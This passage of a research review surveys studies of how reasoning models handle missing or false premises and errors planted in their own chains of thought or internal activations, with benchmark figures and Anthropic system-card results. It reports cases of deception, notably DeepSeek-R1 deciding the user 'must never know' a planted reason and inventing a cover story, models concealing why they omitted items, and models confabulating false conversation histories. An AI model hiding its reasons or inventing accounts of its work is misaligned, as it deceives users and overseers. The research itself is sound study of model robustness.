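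*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) removes a premise from each problem instead of making one false, so the remaining premises no longer determine a single answer. If a problem says that pens cost $2 each and asks what Ana paid, but omits how many she bought, the right response is to say that the number is missing and stop. The reasoning models in the study wrote long, repetitive chains of thought without identifying the gap. Lack of room to think can't explain this failure, because a short problem with an obvious gap should be easy to diagnose.

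Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, including some with false premises. Training models to reason made them decline 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not remove the problem.

This result is consistent with the benefit of reasoning in the five-level experiment if reasoning makes models more inclined to give a definite answer. That would help with false claims, where the accurate response is a definite no, but hurt when the accurate response is that the question has no definite answer. Sathyanathan and colleagues found fewer neutral responses with reasoning on, and accuracy on mixed claims fell for four of the six models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 18.5% to 5.0%. Arena offers a similar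 explanation for the nonsense questions. It suggests that training rewards a model for solving whatever problem it receives, so the model uses extra reasoning to build an answer.

*Soohak* (2026) applies the test to research-level mathematics. Its flawed problems come from submissions that the organisers rejected for logical errors or missing assumptions. To get credit, a model must say that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. Declining without engaging with the mathematics counts as wrong, so a model cannot gain credit by refusing indiscriminately, as it could on BullshitBench.

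### False premises in Anthropic's system cards

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing tests of the new model, Anthropic reports asking it about made-up concepts, theories and research. Each question has two forms. The direct form asks whether the thing exists, while the indirect form asks, for example, how people typically apply it. This is close to comparing the first and third levels of firmness, but with invented premises. Anthropic had made the questions considerably harder because an earlier version no longer distinguished between its models.

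*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of part of the card, gives honesty rates of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic calls a model dishonest if it rejects the premise in the direct form but accepts it in the indirect one. "Dishonest" is a strong word, since the indirect question may not prompt the model to check the premise as the direct one does. The later cards define the score as the share of premises a model rejects in both forms. A model that accepts the invented theory in both forms therefore also loses points, so the score cannot show how much of the failure comes from the wording.

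A second test uses science and mathematics problems in which the user proposes a wrong answer, either neutrally or with pressure to accept it. It ranks the models differently from the test on made-up concepts. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was the best so far at rejecting made-up concepts, but did worse than Mythos Preview when the user proposed a wrong answer. In June, Anthropic reported that the newer Claude Mythos 5 came second to Opus 4.8 on made-up concepts. When the user proposed a wrong answer, Mythos 5 did as well as Mythos Preview and better than all the Opus models.

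The rankings may differ because the problems mainly test whether a model can work out the right answer, while the made-up concepts test whether it will say that there is nothing to explain. Opus 4.8 avoided factual errors largely by admitting uncertainty, whereas Mythos 5 more often attempted an answer. Mythos 5 also did worse when a prompt referred to something absent, such as an attachment the user never sent. It avoided inventing the missing material in 82% of these prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 94% for Mythos Preview.

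Neither of the next two cards lists a false-premise test. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a model that declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and more often follows system prompts to assert falsehoods it judges fairly harmless. Both tendencies could make a model more likely to accept an invented premise, but greater knowledge could offset them, and the cards do not measure the net effect.

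## Wrong steps inserted into a model's own reasoning

Obedience can't explain why a model follows a wrong step inserted into its own reasoning, because no one has asked it to accept that step, whereas a user who asks a loaded question may want the model to accept its premise.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. The researchers had a language model rewrite one sentence of a chain of thought to contain a mistake, deleted everything after it and let the original model continue. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. When the planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That was not among the five options, and the model chose 4.67%, although the correct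 7.2% was slightly closer. Averaged over the possible positions, a mistake changed the answer in roughly half of cases on algebra problems but only 7% on easy science questions. An unchanged answer may mean that the model corrected the mistake or that it never relied on the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues inferred the second, which is plausible for chains that averaged only four sentences.

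### One altered step in correct reasoning

Reasoning models write far longer chains, which gives them more opportunity to notice and repair a mistake. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine of them, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 problems in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They altered each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points, in seven ways, and sampled eight continuations each time, for a total of 2.9 million chains of thought.

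One problem asks for a two-digit number. Writing a 5 in front of it gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N = 64. The seven alterations looked like this:

| Alteration | What the model found in its reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | The new number written as 500 + 10a + b |
| Paraphrase | All the reasoning so far, in other words |
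| Random characters | A step made unreadable by stray letters and symbols |
| Unrelated text | A Wikipedia passage about slavery and the US Constitution |
| Wrong step | A faulty continuation of the argument |
| False fact | An invented rule about multiplying by nine |
| Unrelated reasoning | The opening of a chain of thought about bias in machine learning |

The invented rule amounts to 9N = 500 + N − 10, whereas the problem requires 9N = 500 + N + 12. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the condition in the problem. It could reject the rule without checking whether it held in general, because the rule contradicted the problem.

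The published example of a wrong step for this problem is correct. It states that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times that number, which is the condition given in the problem. A language model wrote these steps and was told to make them plausible but wrong. If it often wrote correct steps instead, this alteration was milder than its name suggests.

Von Recum and colleagues mainly report majority robustness, the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. This measure considers only final answers, so it also counts silent corrections. It filters out occasional chance failures, but it also hides moderate damage. If an alteration made a model fail in one out of five continuations on every problem, majority robustness would still be about 94%.

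By this measure, most models recovered almost completely from most alterations in all three subjects. The smallest model did worst, and early alterations reduced recovery more than late ones, although other studies conflict on the effect of position. Most models also recovered from repeated errors. In the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues planted up to five wrong steps, starting 30% of the way through, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

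| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The study used only problems that all nine models could solve, so a model that noticed an error could usually work out the right answer. Recovery may be much rarer on problems near the limit of a model's ability. The smallest model may have solved some of the problems by luck and would fail them on a second attempt even without a planted error, so the 63.4% probably overstates the damage from planted errors.

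### Expressed doubt, paraphrase and "Wait"

The "Wait, no" in the two-digit problem is a typical response to an alteration. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify whether each of the 20 sentences after an alteration expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unaltered reasoning, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose immediately after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. The rise was smallest when the planted step was correct and larger when it was noise or an error. The share was only slightly higher in chains that later reached the right answer, so expressed doubt weakly predicts recovery.

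Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any planted falsehood did. It removed many expressions of doubt, leaving them in only 6.8% of sentences, and the models then expressed doubt in only 7.6% of the sentences they wrote themselves. Seven of the nine models also wrote chains that were 22 to 62% shorter. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important means of recovery and that paraphrasing suppresses it.

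The rewording affected more than doubt, though. GPT-5.1 judged 92 to 98% of the paraphrases equivalent to the originals, depending on the subject, so a few had also lost or changed some content. Lanham and colleagues found earlier that paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy, but their model's four-sentence chains probably contained little self-correction for it to remove.

Adding the word "Wait" after an alteration tests the role of doubt more directly, because it changes nothing else. On the logic problems, it raised majority robustness by at most about 1 percentage point after wrong steps and false facts, where recovery was already nearly complete. When the alteration was the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, it added 20.5 points at the earliest position and 6.6 to 10.9 points at the later ones. Models apparently express enough doubt on their own after a false statement,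 but not always after a change of subject.

Models also write more when they recover. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the reasoning 9 to 32% longer and a false fact made it 11 to 66% longer. The Wikipedia passage made it 53 to 665% longer, although it was the easiest insertion to recognise as out of place. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose reasoning grew about fivefold even after a correct step, so the extra length had little to do with errors.

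### Reasoning that begins with an unhelpful thought

Recovery was much poorer in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, where the planted text comes at the very start of the reasoning, before the model has written anything. The main tests used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. One question gives the values of a polynomial p of degree 5 at the whole numbers from 2 to 7 and asks for p(8), which is 3/56. The researchers planted four types of thought:

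| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler about working step by step, with nothing about the question |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | Reasoning about p(6) for a similar polynomial of degree 3 |
| Incorrect | Faulty reasoning about the actual question, ending in 1/9 |

They also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts to shorter versions, the shortest of which kept only the first 10%.

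When asked directly, the larger models almost always recognised that an irrelevant thought addressed a different question. They were much worse at identifying incorrect thoughts, but the instructions made this harder by telling them not to solve the question themselves.

When the models' own reasoning began with these same thoughts, accuracy fell for every type, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. The largest drops followed irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting thoughts. A thought's implausibility therefore did little to protect the models from it. Photosynthesis is a very implausible starting point for a polynomial problem, and the models could tell that it was irrelevant when asked. Yet starting with it lowered accuracy more than starting with the first tenth of a misdirecting thought, which does concern polynomials.

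The smallest of the five models recovered from the shortest irrelevant thoughts better than the largest, scoring 1.3 times as high. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. The advantage of small models faded as the planted thought grew longer.

The researchers also read 60 outputs that the 70-billion-parameter model produced after short irrelevant thoughts. In 16 of the 30 successes, the model noted in its reasoning that it had been addressing the wrong question. In 9, it returned to the real question only in its final response, and in the other 5 it was right by chance. In 28 of the 30 failures, the model continued with the planted subject. It expressed doubt at least once in 29 of the 30, but about details of the irrelevant problem. Doubt apparently helps only if it is about the actual mistake, which may be why it predicted recovery so weakly in von Recum and colleagues' work.

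Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but accuracy in those cases still reached at most about half its normal level. After the other kinds of planted thought, the gain was 2 to 13 points. A general instruction to watch for mistakes had almost no effect.

### Why the two studies disagree

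Von Recum and colleagues object that the other experiment is less realistic and closer to an attack on the prompt, because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. Their own results suggest that this difference doesn't explain the disagreement. In one test, they altered a chain of thought and had a different model continue it, and the outcome depended almost entirely on which model continued it. QwQ-32B had a majority robustness of 99.3% with its own reasoning and 97.1% with the weakest model's. The weakest model scored 65.3% with its own reasoning and 67.1% with QwQ-32B's.

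Models also have trouble recognising changes to their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains in each test and warned four large open-weight models of possible changes. The models generally detected changes only a little better than by guessing, and did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's. In a further test, the models were told that a chain contained an inserted irrelevant step and had to locate it. They succeeded in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases on one set of exam questions. For a deleted or paraphrased step, the success rate was in the low single digits.

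Models that react to a strange word usually don't work out where it came from. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), software replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as the model was writing. All 19 models became less certain of their next words, but they stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of replies. When they mentioned the oddity, they typically attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user.

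The amount of correct reasoning that remains explains the disagreement better. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) kept the first 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a model's correct reasoning and then inserted the opening fifth of the same model's reasoning about another question. The average recovery rate was 74.9% on mathematical questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, and 59.1% on coding questions. QwQ-32B, which recovered almost completely from a single altered step, recovered 79.7% of the time on the mathematical questions. Foreign text can't explain these failures, because each model had written all the reasoning itself, and neither can questions that were too hard.

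Recovery was worst when the inserted reasoning came at the very start, even though models usually open by restating the question and have solved little of it by the 20% mark. Li and Goyal suspected that the restatement was important. When they kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, average recovery rose above 83.5% for 13 of the 15 models. The user's message already contained the question, so the paragraph probably helped by giving the model something to return to within its own reasoning.

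This fits both earlier results. Von Recum and colleagues kept roughly the first tenth or more of the reasoning, which would usually include the restated question, and in most cases altered only one step. In the unhelpful-thoughts study, the planted thought was all the reasoning the model had.

Among the planted 10% thoughts, those about an unrelated question did more harm than those about a similar one. A wrong step about the right question often conflicts with something nearby, as the rule about multiplying by nine conflicted with the condition in the problem. Reasoning about an unrelated topic, such as photosynthesis, can be correct in every line and still not address the user's question. To detect this, a model has to compare the whole line of reasoning with the question, because checking each step against the previous one won't reveal the problem.

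A change of subject can't explain all of the harm, because the incorrect thoughts addressed the right question and still hurt performance severely. They were full solutions that ended in a wrong answer, so the model could accept that answer without further work. They also covered only questions that a weak model had answered wrongly at least once in five attempts, so the set was harder than average.

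How model size affects recovery remains unclear. Larger models generally recovered better from single altered steps but worse from short irrelevant thoughts. Li and Goyal found that general ability predicted recovery poorly. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered in only 33.4% of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% on the benchmarks and recovered in 98.4%.

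The way a model learned to reason seems to matter more. Li and Goyal trained some small models on correct solutions by AM-Thinking-32B and others on correct solutions by QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The groups did about equally well on ordinary problems, but the models taught by AM-Thinking recovered from inserted wrong steps less often, so they had picked up this weakness from correct solutions. Further reinforcement learning closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest this is because reinforcement learning exposes a model to failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them, while training on finished solutions shows it only successful ones.

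### Errors in a model's own output and in a user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error less readily in their own output than in a user's message. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. When this answer was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there. When the same words were in the user's message, the model responded that the answer is 2. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

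blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's output) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

On school-level word problems with a planted mistake, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 1.9% of cases when the mistake was in its own output and 65.2% when it was in the user's message. The blind spot, meaning the relative drop in accuracy between the two, is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the errors were the same in both positions.

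Models may correct fewer errors in their own replies than in user messages because of where the errors appear, rather than because they trust their own statements more. "The answer is 3" looks like the end of a reply, so the model will most likely stop there, while a user's message always requires a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whom the error is attributed to from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Adding "Wait" after the error, which forces the model to continue, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

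The blind spot was small in reasoning models and sometimes negative. R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 91.6% of the word problems when the mistake was in its own output and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. The smaller R1-Distill-Llama-8B still had a blind spot of 0.49 on trivial questions like the sum above, but almost none on the hardest set of problems. Perhaps the model is less likely to recheck a one-line answer to an easy question because the answer already looks complete.

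Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In the datasets commonly used to train ordinary assistants, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets of model-written reasoning, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced the model's blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not mathematical, but the improvement carried over to mathematical problems, so the model probably learned a general habit of rechecking.

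Planted errors may be easier for models to correct than their own. Tsui also collected errors that three small non-reasoning models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The gap in knowledge that produced an error would often also prevent the model from seeing it, wherever it appeared. The high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found therefore probably overestimate how often models repair their own mistakes.

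## Absurd and reasonable justifications inserted into the reasoning

A model can check a wrong mathematical step against the problem, but it has no similar reference for checking a decision. Hao and colleagues planted decisions in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. Each decision ruled out an item the model would almost certainly have named, with either an absurd or a reasonable-sounding justification.

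### Leaving out the obvious item

The experiment used 50 requests for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century or the most famous beverage companies. The researchers sampled answers in advance and found an item for each request that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein or Coca-Cola. Each model then answered every request 100 times without planted text, 100 times with the absurd justification and 100 times with the reasonable one, for a total of 45,000 answers.

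The absurd justification was almost the same for every item: the writer hates humans, and the item is a human or was written or founded by one. The reasonable justifications were specific to the item, such as the misuse of Einstein's name or the link between Coca-Cola's marketing and unhealthy sugar consumption. The table shows the percentage of answers that still named the item.

| Model | No planted text | Absurd reason | Reasonable reason |
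|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

If models discounted implausible premises, they would keep the item more often after the absurd reason than after the reasonable one. Only Qwen3-235B did so, and only by one percentage point. DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite, with uptake of about 74% for the absurd reason and 56% for the reasonable one. It also kept some items far more often than others, with a standard deviation across requests of over 30 points for both reasons.

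The published figures for Qwen3-8B are not quite consistent. The average drop with the reasonable justification was 85.7 points, but a statistical appendix covering 46 of the 50 requests gives a median drop of 58.3. If the drop was at most 58.3 points for half of those 46 requests, the average over all 50 could not exceed about 81. The appendix gives a median drop of 83.2 for the absurd justification, so if the medians are right, the absurd justification worked considerably better on this model too.

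In a smaller test with ten requests, Hao and colleagues varied the length of the list. With the absurd reason, the item remained in 18% of lists of three, 12% of lists of five and 27% of lists of eight. With the reasonable reason, it remained in 39%, 35% and 48%.

### Why the absurd reason worked

The absurd text was more emphatic than the reasonable one, so Hao and colleagues also tried a milder version, in which the writer merely doesn't like humans and thinks it "better to skip" the item. The item remained in 28.1% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, 7.4% of Qwen3-235B's and 8.3% of Qwen3-8B's, almost exactly as before, so emphasis explains little of the effect. But the milder text still stated the decision twice, at the start and at the end, while the reasonable text stated it once. This repetition could account for some or all of the difference in DeepSeek-R1.

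The experiment also lacks a version where the decision is inserted without a justification, so we can't tell whether either justification had any effect. The models may simply have carried out a decision that appeared in their own reasoning, and the justification given for it may have made little difference.

Following a decision is also different from accepting a false claim. The decision "I should avoid Einstein" is neither true nor false, and a list of great scientists has no single right answer. Leaving Einstein out is odd, but it doesn't contradict later reasoning the way a wrong sum might.

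The reasonable justifications are also irrelevant. Misuse of Einstein's name has no bearing on how great a scientist he was, and the sugar in Coca-Cola has no bearing on how famous the company is. A careful reasoner would disregard both kinds of justification, so the experiment compares irrelevant reasons that sound reasonable with irrelevant reasons that sound absurd. The results still count against the idea that models discount implausible premises, because an absurd reason should at least have prompted the models to reconsider, and it usually didn't.

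### Reasons that bear on the answer

Relevant justifications do affect models. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people and 17 language models rated the plausibility of the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 everyday questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote one short reason for each answer and one against it.

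One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. The reason given for this answer is that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the reason given against it is that many people share theirs. Neither reason adds information about the person. The table shows how the reasons changed the average rating on CommonsenseQA, one of the two question sets.

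| Answer and reason given | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reason for | −0.44 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Correct, reason against | −1.08 | −1.74 | −1.21 |
| Correct, both | −0.65 | −0.54 | −0.36 |
| Wrong, reason for | +0.45 | +1.03 | +0.92 |
| Wrong, reason against | −0.45 | −0.76 | −0.47 |
| Wrong, both | −0.17 | +0.25 | +0.30 |

A single supporting reason raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by about one point, twice as much as it raised people's. People, but not the models, rated correct answers lower after reading a reason for them, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem open to doubt.

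Answers with initial ratings one point higher typically gained about half a point less (or lost half a point more) after a reason was added. Palta and colleagues call this anchoring on the initial rating, but some of the effect must come from the scale, since an answer already rated near 5 has little room to rise.

These results suggest that a premise's plausibility is hard to vary separately from its justification, because a justification can make the premise more plausible. They don't show whether the quality of a justification matters, since GPT-4o wrote all of them to be convincing and the study had no absurd ones for comparison.

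### Whether models notice planted text

An absurd sentence could also lose influence because it makes the model suspect that it didn't write the text. Wang and colleagues measured suspicion and influence separately. When the planted text opposed Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model disowned planted reasoning in 34% of cases, planted openings to an answer in 35% and planted earlier replies in 9%.

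To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the planted text without changing its argument. Rewording raised the odds that Opus 4.5 would disown the text by a factor of 4.73, which would take a 20% rate of disowning to about 54%. When the text argued against the model's preference, the odds of disowning it rose by a factor of only 1.74, but the odds that the model would revert to its usual answer rose by a factor of 32.4. Rewording had no clear effect on reversion.

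The large effect on reversion is partly due to how resistance is defined. A model that ignores the planted text and gives its usual answer counts as resisting if the text opposed that answer, but not if the text supported it.

Opus 4.5 may have detected planted reasoning more often because the researchers had to put it in an imitation reasoning block. When the model explained why it had disowned planted reasoning, it mentioned an unusual structure in 97% of cases, mostly the visible tag that opened the block. Detection also fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two kinds of planted text when the writer of that text had five of the model's own replies to imitate.

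Some models usually disown planted text written in an absurd style, but others rarely do. Wang and colleagues rewrote planted text in pirate dialect, in capitals with many exclamation marks, and in a cutesy internet style. Opus 4.5 disowned 88 to 93% of these texts. DeepSeek V3 disowned none of the pirate or capitalised texts and 7.5% of the cutesy ones, and Qwen3-Coder's rates were similarly low. The models that omitted Einstein come from the same families as DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Coder, so the capitals in the absurd justification probably didn't lead them to recognise it as planted.

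Absurd content had a different effect. Wang and colleagues also used 331 higher-stakes questions about ethics and whether the model would endorse statements about, for example, seeking power. Resistance to planted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8% for Opus 4.5 and from 30.1% to 66.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. But Opus 4.5's detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing. In one example, a planted reply argued that waking a niece for school was immoral because it disrupted her sleep. When asked for a final answer, the model rejected the argument but still accepted that it had written it, saying that waking her was fine and that its first response had been "overthinking it".

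Models therefore resisted absurd conclusions but often acted on an absurd reason when the conclusion was harmless. This could be because they mainly checked whether the conclusion was acceptable and examined the reason less closely. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and neither varied the absurdity of the reason and the conclusion separately.

Models seldom raise the possibility of tampering on their own. Without a warning, the four open-weight models that Napa and colleagues tested did no better than chance at detecting it. Even with a warning, their accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was about the right problem but didn't follow from the reasoning before it. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations with replaced replies, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever objected unprompted.

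### What models say about the omission

After a model left out the expected item, Hao and colleagues asked it why. They counted an answer as an acknowledgement only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. As a control, they planted a sound reason for leaving out something that didn't belong, such as Newton in a list of 20th-century scientists. The table shows the percentage of acknowledgements.

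| Model | Absurd reason | Reasonable reason | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 35.3 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9 | 70.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 14.2 | 95.2 |

The plausibility of a planted reason affected whether models acknowledged it much more than whether they followed it. The control doesn't show that models can report what was in their reasoning, because a model would say that Newton lived too early even if no one had planted that reason. It shows only that the scoring can recognise an acknowledgement.

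The three models also acknowledged the absurd reason at low rates when the wording was milder (6.6%, 19.2% and 3.1% of cases) and when the stated motive was a wish to deceive humans (4.7%, 19.6% and 2.8%). Neither the capitals nor the hatred therefore explains the low rates.

In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 recalled the hatred of humans in its reasoning, decided that the user "must never know", and looked for a cover story. It settled on claiming that Einstein's work from 1905 to 1915 technically predated the 20th century. The system prompt had said that only the model could read its reasoning, which may have encouraged the secrecy.

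In the Lincoln case, the position of the planted instruction also affected whether DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it to the user. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model said it had left Lincoln out at the user's request, although the planted text called this the model's own decision. When the same text was in the system prompt, the model claimed to have favoured presidents who reshaped the country's borders or government, and it gave a similar explanation when the text was in its reasoning.

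Hao and colleagues also looked for signs of concealment inside Qwen3-8B. Before the model began its explanation, they measured a pattern of internal activity associated with flattering or pleasing users. On average, this measure was above zero when the model went on to hide the absurd reason, and below zero when it went on to acknowledge the reason or when there had been no planted text. The comparison is suggestive but rests on few acknowledgements, at most about 50 of the 5,000 follow-up answers given the 1% acknowledgement rate.

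### Injected topics and invented histories

An experimenter can also plant a premise without adding any text. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, first gave a model a request such as "Write a haiku about a quark" and recorded its internal activity at the end of the prompt. Ou removed a component that such prompts have in common, which left a pattern v specific to quarks. While the model processed a request for a haiku about a cellphone, Ou added this pattern to its activity h across a range of layers:

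h ← h + v

The model then wrote its reasoning and haiku without further interference. Ou tested six open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on eight pairs of topics. When asked to quote the request, the models named the injected topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Four of the models reliably finished a haiku, and 95 of their 96 haikus were about the injected topic.

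Adding a warning to the prompt hardly helped. Even when the warning named the true topic, only 3% of the haikus were about that topic alone. Warnings that something was off, or that the model should reread the request, raised this to 4%. The models more often included both topics, in up to 13% of haikus.

In some cases, a model explained the contradiction by inventing an earlier event in the conversation. When one user asked for a haiku about a quark and the injected topic was antibiotics, the model reasoned that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected themselves. Ou examined 72 chains of thought that the 7-billion-parameter model produced after a warning, 24 for each kind of warning. Invented events appeared in 8% of chains after the vague warning, 33% after the instruction to reread and 46% after the warning that named the true topic. The other chains simply asserted the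 injected topic. These percentages are approximate, because invented events were hard to distinguish from misreadings of the warning, and a human and an AI judge agreed only moderately (κ = 0.59).

The invented history is false but not an unreasonable guess. A model that finds two topics in a request has to explain them somehow, and users change their minds far more often than anyone edits a model's internal activity. A haiku about antibiotics is no less plausible than one about a quark, so this experiment doesn't test whether models discount implausible premises.

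Ou argues that the injection changes what the model believes about its request. When Ou instead put the other topic in the request as ordinary text and added a warning that named a different topic, the model followed the warning in six of eight cases, so the injected topic was much harder to override than a written one. Ou also discusses whether the injection might distort how the model reads its input. But the model still misquoted its request in seven of eight cases when the injection applied only to a later instruction to quote the request, and not to the request or the warning.

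Jack Lindsey found in 2025 that models can sometimes notice and name a concept injected into their activity. Ou suggests that those models could compare the injected concept with an intact representation of the prompt, whereas the injection in Ou's experiment had altered that representation. This explanation is plausible but untested, and larger models that are more able to report on their internal states might do better than the ones Ou used.

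In a single trial, Ou injected a rule that the model should answer requests for a haiku with a sonnet. When the user then said they had asked for a haiku, the model wrote one, but its reasoning still wrongly treated the sonnet as an earlier request and the correction as a change of mind.

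## Task difficulty and the position of a wrong step

Von Recum and colleagues did not settle whether models recover as well on harder questions, so Jia and Mu tested this. Jia and Mu used the non-reasoning model Gemma-2-9B and three standard tests: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks).

The researchers kept the questions that the model answered correctly in at least three written steps. They then changed one step at the one-quarter, halfway or three-quarter point and had the model continue from there, which produced 21,238 continuations.

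### Seven kinds of wrong step

The table lists the seven kinds of change and how often each led to error propagation. The first two apply to calculations, and the other five to reasoning in words.

| Change | What it does | School arithmetic | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic change | Alters a number | 8.6% | – | – |
| Operation swap | Replaces an operator, such as + with − | 2.6% | – | – |
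| Confidence injection | States a wrong answer as certain | – | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Wrong elimination | Rules out the right answer | – | 26.4% | 43.4% |
| Reversed logic | Flips a conclusion | – | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| False analogy | Adds a misleading comparison | – | 20.5% | 41.3% |
| Premise contradiction | Denies a factual claim | – | 8.5% | 32.4% |

In one example, a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but the planted step changes the 3 to 7, for a total of 12. Continuing with 12 counts as error propagation, and pointing out that the number in the problem is 3 counts as self-correction. Silent correction, in which the model concludes that she has 8 apples without mentioning the error, was by far the most common outcome in school arithmetic.

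Confidence injection, which states a wrong answer as certain, did the most harm on both tests that used it, and denying a fact did the least. Firm wording could explain this ranking, but the ranking changed when Jia and Mu later tried the same five changes on school arithmetic. Confidence injection also gives the model a ready-made answer, which may matter more than the tone.

### More propagation on harder tasks

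This table shows error propagation for three models, with each model's ordinary accuracy on the test in brackets.

| Model | School arithmetic | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on the tests where the model was less accurate. This is clearest among the knowledge questions, which all have four options and received the same five changes. Gemma's propagation rate was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where it normally answers 93% of questions correctly, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it normally answers 36% correctly.

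This is probably because a model can reach an easy answer in more than one way. It can add 5 and 3 from the question regardless of the previous line, much as a model that assigns high probability to its own estimate can resist an anchor. On a hard question, the written steps contain results that the model can't easily reproduce, so it has to build on them.

The third model learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. It was the least accurate of the three on school arithmetic and hard reasoning, yet it propagated far fewer errors than Llama on every test. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking that comes from reasoning training. But they planted the wrong steps in the numbered solution that the model writes after its chain of thought. By then the model had presumably already worked out the problem and could take the right result from its earlier reasoning. The low propagation rates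 are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a wrong step in the chain of thought.

### Separating difficulty from the kind of change

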